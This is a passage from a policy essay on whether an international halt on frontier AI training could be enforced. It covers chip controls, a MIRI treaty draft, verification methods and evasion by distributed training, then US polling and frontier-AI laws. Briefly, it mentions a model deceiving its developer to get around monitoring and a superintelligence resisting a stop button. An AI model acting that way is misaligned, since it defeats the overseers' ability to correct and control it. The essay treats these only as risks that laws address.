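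However, a leak that hardly matters to a country trying to stay ahead could ruin a halt. The low end of Epoch AI's range is 290,000 H100s. If someone gathered that many in one place and ran them at 40% of their full speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second each, they would perform 10²⁷ operations, Aguirre's proposed cap on training, in about 100 days. The smuggled chips actually went to many different buyers, and some orders were for only a few hundred chips. But if a single violation could be fatal, as Yudkowsky believed, a limit with leaks this large would not be enough.

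Chip smuggling would probably be less common under a halt that both the American and Chinese governments supported. Selling smuggled Nvidia chips is legal in China, where most of the buyers are, so American investigators get no help from the police there. The Chinese government is able to control what its companies buy. It let ByteDance and Tencent bring in only about 20,000 of the 200,000 H200s that the US government had cleared them to buy. But a halt would also cut off the legal supply, which would make smuggling more profitable.

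American policy may have weakened the controls as much as smugglers have. Before the April 2025 ban, Chinese companies legally bought H20s equivalent to about 220,000 H100s. If EconoTimes' figure is roughly right, the H200s waiting in Hong Kong have nearly as much computing power as all the chips smugglers had brought in by the end of 2025. Trump loosened the rules to please a large company, raise revenue and improve relations with Beijing. A government would be tempted to abandon a halt for the same reasons. This supports the critics' doubt that governments would keep up a restriction, but not their claim that governments can't enforce one.

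The American government has considerable power over companies at home. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) describes a letter that required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled the affected models for everyone. The order concerned the use of finished models, and Anthropic has since released new versions of Fable. Still, one letter led to the withdrawal of some of the most advanced AI in the world from all its users, and the government did not have to pursue smugglers to enforce it.

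The controls disprove the claim that nobody can enforce limits on AI, but they do not show whether anyone could enforce a halt, because they have only restricted a rival's computing power. The United States has not tried to limit the chips of its own companies, which own most of the world's supply.

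## Whether control over chips could enforce a halt for everyone

A country gives up little by imposing export controls. Under a halt, American companies would also have to stop training bigger models, and the United States would give up the lead that its export controls protect. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for such a halt for MIRI, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They admit that the United States would lose its lead and that the treaty would hurt industry and financial markets. Wanting to hold back a rival would not justify these losses, so a government would have to believe that the next models are dangerous no matter who builds them.

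A halt also requires much more checking than export controls do. To enforce export controls, American officials have to find out where chips went. Under a halt, they would also have to show China what chips in the United States are doing, including any in military data centers, and China would have to show them the same.

Over time, better training methods also weaken a halt more than they weaken export controls. Export controls work as long as the rival stays behind, and a method that spreads to both countries leaves the gap about where it was. A halt depends on a fixed ceiling on computing power, and each better method lets people build stronger systems without exceeding it.

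### A treaty on paper

Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would count the arithmetic operations used to train a model. Governments would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using existing models, but could put no more than 10²³ operations into training them further. The 10²⁴ ceiling is a thousandth of the cap Aguirre proposed, and about a third of what DeepSeek used to train V3. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody can tell in advance how large a run would be dangerous.

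Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a registered facility open to inspectors. Governments would have 120 days to find and list these clusters, and would then update the list every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data center. The drafters calculate that 16 H100s need about a week for 10²² operations and two years for 10²⁴, so the owner of an unregistered cluster could break the ban only very slowly.

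The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, which other countries could join later. A country under suspicion would have five days to explain itself. If the Council ordered a "challenge inspection", the country would have to open the site within 24 hours. Violators would face closer monitoring, sanctions or the loss of their chips. As a last resort, other countries could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize the chips or destroy them by military force. This is close to what Yudkowsky proposed in 2023, but it adds a procedure.

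The procedure's obvious weakness is that the Council can order a challenge inspection only by consensus, so either the United States or China could veto an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the drafters took as their model, requires three-quarters of its council to stop an inspection. The drafters partly make up for this weakness by having both countries run their own intelligence efforts and giving both everything the inspectors learn, and a veto would also look very suspicious.

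### What inspectors could check today

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how rival states could check compliance with almost any rule about large-scale AI. The paper does not argue for a halt, and three of its five authors work at RAND, an American research organization. States would need to confirm what declared data centers are doing and make sure that nobody has undeclared ones. Drawing on 18 expert interviews, the paper describes six largely independent ways to do this. Three rely on people (whistleblowers, staff interviews, and national intelligence agencies) and need little new technology. The other three rely on security features inside chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. Baker and colleagues think states could probably get around these technical methods until engineers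 have done much more work on them.

| Method | What it could reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Registers, sales records, satellite images, power data | Where large data centers are | Available |
| Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | Hidden sites and false declarations | Available, but of unknown reliability |
| Inspectors and cameras on site | Whether chips are switched off, and some of what they do when on | Available, but intrusive |
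| Sensors and traffic recorders outside the chips | Whether the work matches the owner's declaration | Prototypes |
| Security features inside the chips | Where a chip is and what it is running | Not yet secure against governments |

The available methods work best on large sites. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data center with 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about one with 1,000, and they expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Yet their proposed treaty sets the limit at 16. At that size, enforcement would depend on sales records, informers and owners who obey the law. Baker and colleagues considered only projects that use thousands of chips for months, so their study supports the MIRI plan for large projects but does not test it for small ones.

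Inspectors could also switch the chips off and let the other side confirm it, a crude method that works now. That would make a halt far more expensive because it would take away the benefits of existing AI. A gentler option is for inspectors to replace the fast cables between chips with slow ones. Chips exchange much more data when they train a model than when they run a finished one, so the owner could still run old models but would struggle to train new ones.

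Security features inside chips would make all this easier. In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre describes chips that report their location, refuse to connect to chips that are not on an approved list, and stop working unless a regulator keeps renewing their license. He thinks today's chips already have the hardware for a first version, because phones use similar features to disable themselves after a theft. But a government could spend years taking apart chips it owns, while a phone thief has little time and only one device. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that features able to hold up against capable states would take two to five years to develop, and in 2025 they had seen little progress since that estimate.

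MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its papers for a machine-learning conference describes a program that detects training from a chip's memory and power use. It also describes a way to reproduce a model's answers exactly, so that inspectors can rerun a declared job and compare the results. Both are research results that no hostile government has yet tried to defeat.

### The lone hacker, with numbers

Cheaper chips alone would only slowly bring AI within reach of Yudkowsky's lone hacker. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), estimate that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation each year as the year before. But the computation needed for a given ability has fallen much faster, because researchers keep finding better methods and data.

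Suppose that a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, and that better methods cut the requirement threefold each year, the standard estimate for 2012 to 2023. A hacker has 100 chips that each do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, roughly what an H100 manages in practice. The training would take:

- Today: 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁶) = 2.5 × 10⁹ seconds, or about 80 years
- After five years: 10²⁶ ÷ 3⁵ ≈ 4 × 10²³ operations, which take about 10⁷ seconds, or four months

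A hundred H100s cost about $3 million in 2025, so a hacker would have to be rich to buy them, and the MIRI draft would require the owner to register them.

Threefold a year now looks too slow. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates 1.6-fold when the training data and model size stay the same. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds rates of 16 to 60 for recent models, but forecasts about 20 for the following year.

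| Yearly improvement | Operations needed after five years | Time with 100 chips | Time with 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 10²⁵ | 8 years | 47 years |
| 3-fold | 4 × 10²³ | 4 months | 2 years |
| 10-fold | 10²¹ | 7 hours | 2 days |

At Epoch AI's best guess, the hacker wins easily. At the top of its range, 50-fold a year, the run would take eight seconds, a result implausible enough to be a good reason not to project these rates five years ahead. The rates come from a small number of models, and companies often keep their training budgets secret. The Epoch AI author says his own guess might change from one day to the next.

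### Would methods keep improving under a halt?

Researchers measured these rates while companies were training larger and larger models, and a halt would end that growth. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but could account for less than 100-fold at small scales. Much of the rest seems to come from a few changes that help more as training runs get larger. One is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In the paper's experiments, it was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶.

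If progress generally works this way, limiting the size of training runs would also reduce what people gain from better methods. It would make new methods harder to find, since researchers could not try them at full size. But the experiments are limited evidence that the hacker would fail, because they stopped at 10¹⁸ operations and the hacker who trains for four months uses about 400,000 times as many. People would also keep the methods they already know during a halt. And Epoch AI notes that models had recently improved without much growth in training computation, probably because of better data.

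OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on good data. A hacker can avoid much of that cost through distillation, which means training a small model on a large model's answers. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's abilities with 3% of the computation. However, distillation is mainly a way to catch up, and the fastest estimates of progress also measure how cheaply someone can match a model that already exists. Under a halt, nobody would be building stronger models to copy, so the hacker would have to make the next advances without that help.

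Better methods would also let large data centers train stronger AI, so anyone who wanted the strongest AI would still need a large data center, which inspectors could find. This would help enforce a halt only if models trained on small clusters were not dangerous enough to matter.

Scher and colleagues do not assume that progress will slow by itself. If methods improved threefold a year, inspectors would have to lower the limit of 16 chips to about five after one year, and would be tracking single chips after two and a half. If methods improved tenfold a year, they would be tracking single chips after 14 months. One discovery could also force years' worth of reductions at once. By one estimate, the transformer alone was worth two years of ordinary progress.

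So the treaty would also ban research into more efficient training and better AI chips. Officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organizations. The drafters estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough to watch. But they concede that a handful of people with ordinary computers could work on an entirely new approach. Even with control over chips, then, advocates of a halt would still face the hardest part of Joy's proposal, which was to limit the pursuit of knowledge.

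Watching researchers achieves little if AI can do the research. Barnett (2026) makes this point in *The Closing Window*, although he works at MIRI and helped draft the treaty. In 2025 he and his co-authors were willing to let people run existing models freely, partly because those models did not seem able to speed up AI research much. By September 2026 Amodei was saying that AI was helping to build its successors. A treaty written now would probably also have to control what people do with finished models, which is much harder than controlling training.

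### Copied models and scattered chips

A hacker may not need to train a model, because one that takes 10,000 chips or more to train can run on a few. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. The 16 H100s that anyone could own without registering have 1.28 terabytes of memory in total, so they could hold such a model. Yudkowsky's prediction has partly come true, in that small groups can now run very capable AI at home because large companies trained it and gave it away.

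Because models are easy to copy, governments would also have to impose a halt before anyone trained a catastrophically dangerous one. If a company trained such a model and then deleted it, other countries would have no reason to feel safe, because training leaves many copies on many chips and nobody knows how to prove that they are all gone. Barnett warns that there is no reliable way to tell when such a model is close.

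Someone who wants to train a new model could divide the work among many small clusters. Companies usually put their chips in one place because chips exchange so much data during training. Kryś, Sharma and Egan report in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) that newer methods cut this traffic a thousandfold or more. That would also make slow cables a less reliable safeguard. Developers can use these methods to link several data centers or pool volunteers' computers. Barnett cites a 2026 project that trained a model with 72 billion parameters over the internet.

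According to MIRI, the researcher Robi Rahman simulated such training and found that less than $4 billion of hardware could pass 10²⁶ operations, even if every cluster was too small for regulators to track. At $500,000 for each set of 16 H100s, $4 billion would buy 8,000 clusters. That is far more than a lone hacker could afford. A government or a very large company could afford it, but would have to hide thousands of purchases and keep everyone involved quiet. Rahman therefore recommends tracking chips and protecting whistleblowers.

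### How long a halt could last

The possibility that a lone hacker could defy a halt is a weak reason not to begin one. While dangerous training still takes thousands of chips, only states and rich companies can defy a halt, and the United States and China together would have a good chance of finding them. The early objection is much stronger against a halt that has to last. Scher and colleagues want one that could continue for decades, and they doubt that five years would be enough. If training methods kept improving threefold a year, five years would cut the hacker's training time from 80 years to four months. If they improved tenfold a year, the same cut would take less than two and a half years.

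The claim that a halt could not be enforced at all should therefore be weakened to the claim that it could not be enforced forever. If both governments cooperated, limits on chips could probably hold for a few years. To hold for longer, they would need to be combined with limits on research, and developing a new idea doesn't require anything like a data center that inspectors could look for.

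## What polls show about public support for slowing AI

Even if the American and Chinese governments could enforce a halt for a few years, they would still need American voters to tolerate it. Among the early critics, Max More thought people would never agree to give up the benefits of new technology, while Yudkowsky feared they would turn against AI. Pollsters now ask Americans about AI almost every month, and most respondents think it is moving too fast.

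### How many people say "too fast"

One of the best recent polls comes from the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, which the Associated Press runs with a research organization at the University of Chicago. The center surveyed 2,140 adults between September 24 and 28, 2026, less than two weeks after the heads of four AI companies endorsed a slowdown and Trump rejected one. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) reports that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly.

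The margin of sampling error was 2.9 percentage points. It would have been 2.1 points for a simple random sample of 2,140 people, but pollsters have to count some people's answers more than others' to match the population, which makes the result less precise. The 2,140 interviews were as informative as about 1,140 from a simple random sample, which is still more than enough to rule out chance as the reason for a gap of 64% to 8%.

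Two other pollsters asked similar questions about the pace of AI earlier in the year, Pew Research Center in February (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026) and YouGov in May for *The Economist* (2026).

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | February 17–23 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
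| YouGov | May 9–11 | 71% | 27% | 2% | – |
| AP-NORC | September 24–28 | 64% | 27% | 8% | – |

Pew's survey differs from the other two polls mainly in that many people said they were not sure. Among those who gave an opinion, 75% thought AI was moving too fast, compared with 71% in the YouGov poll and 65% in AP-NORC's.

The pollsters also recruit respondents differently. Pew and AP-NORC select people at random, while YouGov surveys volunteers who sign up. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) leaves volunteer panels out of its comparison of AI polls because they can give very inaccurate results. In one volunteer poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked its random panel the same question, 3% agreed.

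Roser compared five surveys that asked about AI in different ways, and all five found more negative than positive views. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. Quinnipiac University offered no middle answer when it asked in March whether AI would do more harm or more good, and 55% expected more harm while 34% expected more good. Offering a middle answer changes the percentages a great deal, but negative views are more common either way.

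Wording matters even more for questions about extinction. In September, Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival"; 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. But people can be concerned about a disaster without thinking it likely. When another pollster asked in late spring whether AI was likely to make humanity go extinct, only 27% of voters said it was.

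### Slowing, pausing and stopping

A person can think AI is moving too fast and still oppose any law to slow it, so polls that ask directly about restraint are more useful. But their results depend on which kind of restraint the pollster describes.

In September 2026, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but most still did not support a halt. On this evidence, Amodei's proposals are closer to public opinion than Joy's.

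Other polls have found majority support for a moratorium. Roussel and colleagues cite YouGov polling from 2023 in which about 60% of respondents supported the Future of Life Institute's call for a six-month pause. The institute later commissioned Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), in which just under two-thirds of 2,000 adults backed an immediate pause until developers had proved advanced AI safe. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on the same firm's survey of 1,000 registered voters in late September 2026. In that survey, 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI, defined as smarter than humans at nearly everything, and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it.

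These results can be consistent with the CBS poll, because someone can want AI research to continue more slowly and also want nobody to build a superintelligence. The prohibition that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2025 would ban the development of superintelligence but allow other AI research to continue.

Organizations that want restraint paid for some of these polls, and the questions in those polls tend to be easy to agree with. Few people will say that a company should release something before anyone knows it is safe. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found that 82% of Americans wanted to slow AI down, a figure TIME reported in 2024. Two years later, after a summer of alarming incidents, only 64% told AP-NORC that AI was moving too fast. The institute may have asked a better question, but the gap is a good reason to give more weight to pollsters with no stake in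 the answer.

Academic surveys can have a similar problem, because many people tend to agree with whatever statement they read. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Three statements measured support for slowing AI, and one of them opposed regulation, so the researchers reversed its score. Someone who strongly agreed with every statement would score (7 + 7 + 1) ÷ 3 = 5 on slowing AI, a little above the midpoint of 4. The three statements about banning advanced AI all favored a ban, so the same person would score 7 there and appear to strongly support a ban.

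### When slowing down has a price

People give up nothing by telling a pollster that AI should slow down, so a better test of their support is to ask whether they would still want a slowdown if it meant losing something. Pollsters usually ask Americans about losing the lead over China in AI.

In a December 2025 Fox News poll, about 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach that managed AI's risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*). The polling company Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters in April 2026, and a majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China (Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). Republicans were less supportive of regulation than Democrats, but more of them favored it than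 opposed it.

The closest thing to an experiment comes from America's New Majority Project, which is associated with the Republican politician Newt Gingrich. Its pollsters asked people which AI policies they preferred, asked them to consider the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, and then asked the first question again. The share who wanted Americans to develop AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points to 33%. Half still preferred limits on AI development.

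A reminder about China changes some minds, but even then only a minority wants to go as fast as possible. The 14 points may overstate the effect, because some people change their answers when a pollster repeats a question, and others guess which answer the pollster wants. A proper experiment would mention China to a randomly chosen half of the respondents and ask everyone the question only once. Researchers could also test the effect of a longer campaign, since a president who opposes a slowdown can repeat his warning about China every day for months.

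Support also seems to fall as the proposed restraint becomes more concrete. About 80% chose a "careful approach" in the Fox poll, but only 50% chose "limits on AI development" after thinking about China. Neither question mentioned a halt. Voters who accept stricter rules at the risk of losing the lead may not accept a ban on better models while China keeps building them.

Americans care about leading in AI, but how much they appear to care depends on the answers a poll offers. Gallup found that 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, though most would still keep rules for safety and security even if those rules slowed development. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 43% considered American leadership in AI extremely or very important. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports a similar result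 from the AP-NORC poll, in which slightly under half of adults called it extremely or very important for the government to compete with China on AI, while about 8 in 10 said the same of keeping AI under human control. People can easily agree that a goal is "important", so the stronger wording shows more clearly which goals they would put first.

Many people seem to support slowing AI without believing that the United States has enough of a lead to do it. In Pew's June survey, 31% of men thought China was more advanced in AI and 18% thought the United States was. The figures among women were 41% and 7%. But the best American models are some months ahead. Voters who learned this might be more willing to slow down, or they might decide the lead was worth protecting.

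Voters would also like to avoid choosing between strict AI rules and a lead over China. In a March 2025 Change Research survey, a majority wanted stricter domestic rules even if American companies became less competitive. A majority also wanted to keep the American lead and slow China's AI development. Combining strict domestic rules with export controls would partly satisfy both preferences, while a halt by both countries would mean giving up the lead.

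The polling evidence on Kurzweil's objection about patients who would go without treatment is weaker. In a 2025 Axios and Harris poll, 77% of respondents wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs. The other 23% wanted companies to move fast and speed up breakthroughs, even if that led to mistakes (Axios' *Americans to business* (2025)). The wording favored the slow option, since almost nobody likes mistakes and "breakthroughs" could mean anything from a cancer drug to a better phone.

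Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported that Americans saw benefits from AI for medical advances, but by March 2026 they were divided about its effect on health care. Pollsters could address Kurzweil's objection more directly by asking people whether they would accept a slowdown that delayed treatments for a disease in their own family.

Most Americans would probably see a slowdown as protection for jobs rather than a sacrifice. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, and only 5% expected more. About 8 in 10 people in the AP-NORC poll wanted the government to make protecting workers a high priority. The early critics wrote mostly about the wealth and cures that people would lose by giving up a technology, but many Americans now expect to lose something if AI continues. A slowdown could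 still hurt people who build data centers or own shares in AI companies, and support would probably be lower in a poll that named those losses.

### A worry that few voters act on

Large majorities have little effect on politicians if the voters in them care more about other issues. In a Fox News poll of May 2026, 40% of voters called it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and 37% very urgent (Balara 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). Days later, the online magazine *The Argument* asked 3,008 registered voters to name their two most important issues, and only 6% named AI.

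*The Argument*'s poll also found that 27% of voters thought AI was likely to make humanity go extinct. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 25% of all voters thought so but did not rank AI among their top two issues. So more than nine in ten of those who thought AI would probably end humanity ranked at least two other issues above it.

Some respondents may not have meant their answers literally, since people can choose an answer to a question they have barely considered. Eileen Yam, who studies public opinion on science at Pew, told the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours that AI is not at the front of most people's minds, and that on some questions about a fifth say they are not sure.

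Others who say they want AI slowed may mean it but see nothing they can do. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could imagine self-driving trucks running day and night on his local highway, but added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". Voters also have little reason to expect help from politicians. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, but 39% trusted neither party to do a good job, a larger share than trusted either one.

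*The Argument* finished its poll on June 3, before the OpenAI incident in July and the calls for a slowdown in September. AI may matter more to voters now, but no later poll with the same question shows whether it does.

The gap between the parties may also be growing. In YouGov's early May poll, 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast. YouGov (2026) found 71% and 66% in a poll that began on May 29, and AP-NORC found 76% and 54% in September. The pollsters used different methods, so this comparison cannot prove that Republicans changed their minds. But Trump rejected a slowdown less than two weeks before AP-NORC's interviews began, and many voters follow their party's leader on subjects they haven't thought much about. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported a similar gap a few days after Trump's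 remarks, when 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious.

Even so, most Republicans in the AP-NORC poll disagreed with Trump about the pace of AI. A president who wanted a slowdown would have at least passive support from much of the public in both parties. So far, public pressure has not forced Trump, who opposes a slowdown, to accept one.

### Worried users

More than a billion people use AI, and a defender of the early critics could argue that this use is better evidence of their views than their answers to pollsters. In the United States, AI use has grown quickly along with worry about it. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of adults who never used AI in their personal lives fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% that November, while the share who used it daily rose from 14% to 21%. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*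 (2026) found that 51% used it to research topics in March 2026, even as a growing share expected it to do more harm than good in their daily lives.

The same pattern appears in other rich countries. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports a Gallup finding that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear AI more, which Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West".

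People can reasonably use AI and still want it slowed. One person who stops using a chatbot gives up something useful without slowing AI, so it makes sense to keep using it while hoping a law will slow everyone down. People can also like the models they have and fear the ones companies will build next, and a moratorium on new frontier models would let them keep the ones they have.

Some people who are enthusiastic about AI also support regulating it. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that in the summer of 2026, 65% of Americans, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. ScienceBlog noted that 43% of those who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country agreed.

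The number of people who use AI is much better evidence against relinquishment. Joy's original proposal would now take away a tool that many people use every day, and public support for slowing AI but not stopping it suggests that most Americans would object.

### Support outside the United States

Almost all of these polls are American, and the results would look different elsewhere. Ipsos, a polling company, surveyed 32 countries in 2026 and found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* reported that most people in the United States called AI's present effect on society mixed, while 35% called it negative and 10% positive. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of earlier surveys mainly from the United States and Britain, warned against applying its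 findings to other parts of the world.

These differences give some support to More's doubt that people in desperate need would agree to go without. People in countries with the most to gain from economic growth are often more hopeful about AI, and their governments could reasonably ask why they should wait because rich countries are nervous. But people can be excited about AI and still support a slowdown, and many might be content with the models that already exist.

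Public support for a halt would also matter less in most countries than in the United States and China, which lead in AI. American voters can replace a government that refuses to slow AI down, but Chinese citizens can't, so even a large majority in China would have no direct way to bring about a slowdown.

### Which fear the polls test

The early critics' warnings about the public included bad laws and a loss of standing for safety research. Polls about the pace of AI provide little evidence on either, but they do count against the idea that the public would resent restraint. Most Americans want AI to slow down, and most think the government has regulated it too little. They might still resent particular measures. Joy expected people to object to the loss of privacy that inspections would bring, and support for "stricter rules" doesn't establish that voters would accept inspections of private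 laboratories.

In 2001 Yudkowsky feared that the public would turn against AI and that harm would follow. The large majority unhappy with AI in these polls is what he expected, so it can't be evidence against him, though people sometimes use the same polls to argue that fears of a backlash were mistaken.

The first half of his fear has largely come true. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans the same basic question six times:

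| Date of survey | More concerned than excited | More excited than concerned | Both equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 18% | 45% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 15% | 46% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 10% | 36% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 11% | 38% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 10% | 38% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 9% | 37% |

Nearly all of the change came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. Pew had changed the wording after 2021, but that can't explain the jump, because the 2022 result was almost the same as the 2021 result. During those months, millions of people tried ChatGPT, and prominent researchers warned that AI might cause human extinction. The survey can't show whether ChatGPT or the warnings made people more concerned.

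In Gallup's annual survey with Bentley University, by contrast, attitudes toward AI improved for two years before worsening in 2026 (Gallup, 2026). Semafor reported that the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40% in a year, and reached nearly half among adults under 30. It is therefore safer to conclude that the public is unhappy with AI than that its opinion has steadily worsened.

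Yudkowsky also wrote of panic, but the polls show only that the public has become wary of AI. In an October 2026 Ipsos survey for ABC News and *The Washington Post*, which Roser included in his comparison, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society, and many others had mixed feelings. Few voters had ranked AI among their main concerns that spring.

The polls cannot test the second half of his fear, because people who hope voters will support a sensible slowdown and people who fear they will support a foolish law both expect most of the public to say that AI is moving too fast. Testing that fear requires looking at the laws legislators passed and at what happened to safety researchers as the public grew more hostile to AI.

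## Whether public alarm led to bad laws or harmed safety research

In 2001 Yudkowsky described two futures in which people turned against AI. In the worse one, opponents of AI gained enough power to start banning it, which hurt safety research along with other AI research. No major country has banned AI, so that forecast is untested. In the milder one, people came to see AI as evil but did not change the law. He still expected safety research to lose standing, and he thought a panic would make bad laws more likely. Americans have become wary of AI without banning it, so these milder forecasts can now begin to be tested.

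### What legislators wrote

Yudkowsky's prediction about laws concerned the US Congress, which has passed no law on the safety of frontier models, so the prediction, taken literally, is also untested. But the European Union, California and New York have passed such laws, and these are the best evidence of how legislators regulate powerful AI.

| Law | Who must comply | Main duties | Largest fine |
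|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, presumed to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, protect it from theft, report serious incidents | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with the fullest duties for those earning over $500 million a year | Publish a safety plan and a report on each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
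| New York's RAISE Act (2025, in effect from January 2027) | Much the same large developers | Publish a safety plan, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

These laws require companies to look for dangers, write down how they will handle them and report what goes wrong. None of them requires developers to build unbreakable rules into a model. California's reportable incidents include one close to what safety researchers themselves worry about, in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring and thereby makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

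In a 2017 resolution on robotics, the European Parliament wrote that Asimov's laws should be understood as addressed to the people who design, make and operate robots, since the laws can't be converted into machine code. China has probably come closer than any other major country to prescribing an AI's values by law. Its 2023 rules for chatbots and similar services require their output to uphold "core socialist values". The rules reflect the government's wish to control speech, and Chinese companies have managed to work under them.

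Yudkowsky argued that a review board of eminent scientists would help only if at least one leading project was less competent than the board. Even then, the board might cause chaos by forcing its ideas on all the other projects. This is a good argument against letting officials dictate how to design an AI. It is much weaker against the laws in California and New York, because each company writes its own safety plan and officials don't need to know more than its researchers. The result is fairly close to what Yudkowsky preferred, which was informal pressure from people who could freely judge how well a project was doing. He thought test problems and performance metrics could help them.

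His objection about programmers who write code that only looks modular does apply to the new laws, since a company can publish a safety plan that looks thorough but changes little. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own plan, but it has little power over one whose plan is weak. If these laws fail, it will more likely be because their requirements are too weak than because developers can't meet them.

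Bill Hibbard, who proposed controls on powerful chips in 2003, disputed the prediction early on. Yudkowsky trusted the most advanced projects to have the brightest researchers, who would be the most likely to make AI safe. In *SIAI critique*, Hibbard replied that history shows "the danger of trusting the good intentions of individuals", and that the public usually uses political movements to protect its interests against powerful people. The laws of 2024 and 2025 combine parts of both views by leaving the design to the researchers without making the public rely on good intentions alone.

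The laws are still only weak evidence of how legislators would act in a panic, because they didn't write these laws during one. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, well before ChatGPT, and legislators added the rules for general-purpose models later. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice, which shaped SB 53. Nobody knows what Congress would pass in the month after an AI disaster.

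### Rules that missed their mark

Someone defending the prediction could point to laws that have worked badly. Colorado passed one in 2024 to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The governor signed it with reservations, and legislators postponed it before it took effect. The EU has also postponed its requirements for high-risk uses of AI, largely because the technical standards explaining how to comply were not ready.

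Those European duties include something like the absolute control Yudkowsky expected people to demand. Whoever oversees a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. This makes sense for software that screens job applicants. It would do little against a superintelligence that resisted being stopped, but legislators did not design the rule for that.

The thresholds in the table are based on the amount of training computation, which the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. A fixed threshold will also miss more of the models that matter as training methods improve, unless officials keep lowering it.

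The late standards and crude measurements are real defects, but they are common in technology law. A legislature could fix them without first understanding how to make a superintelligence safe.

### The votes against data centers

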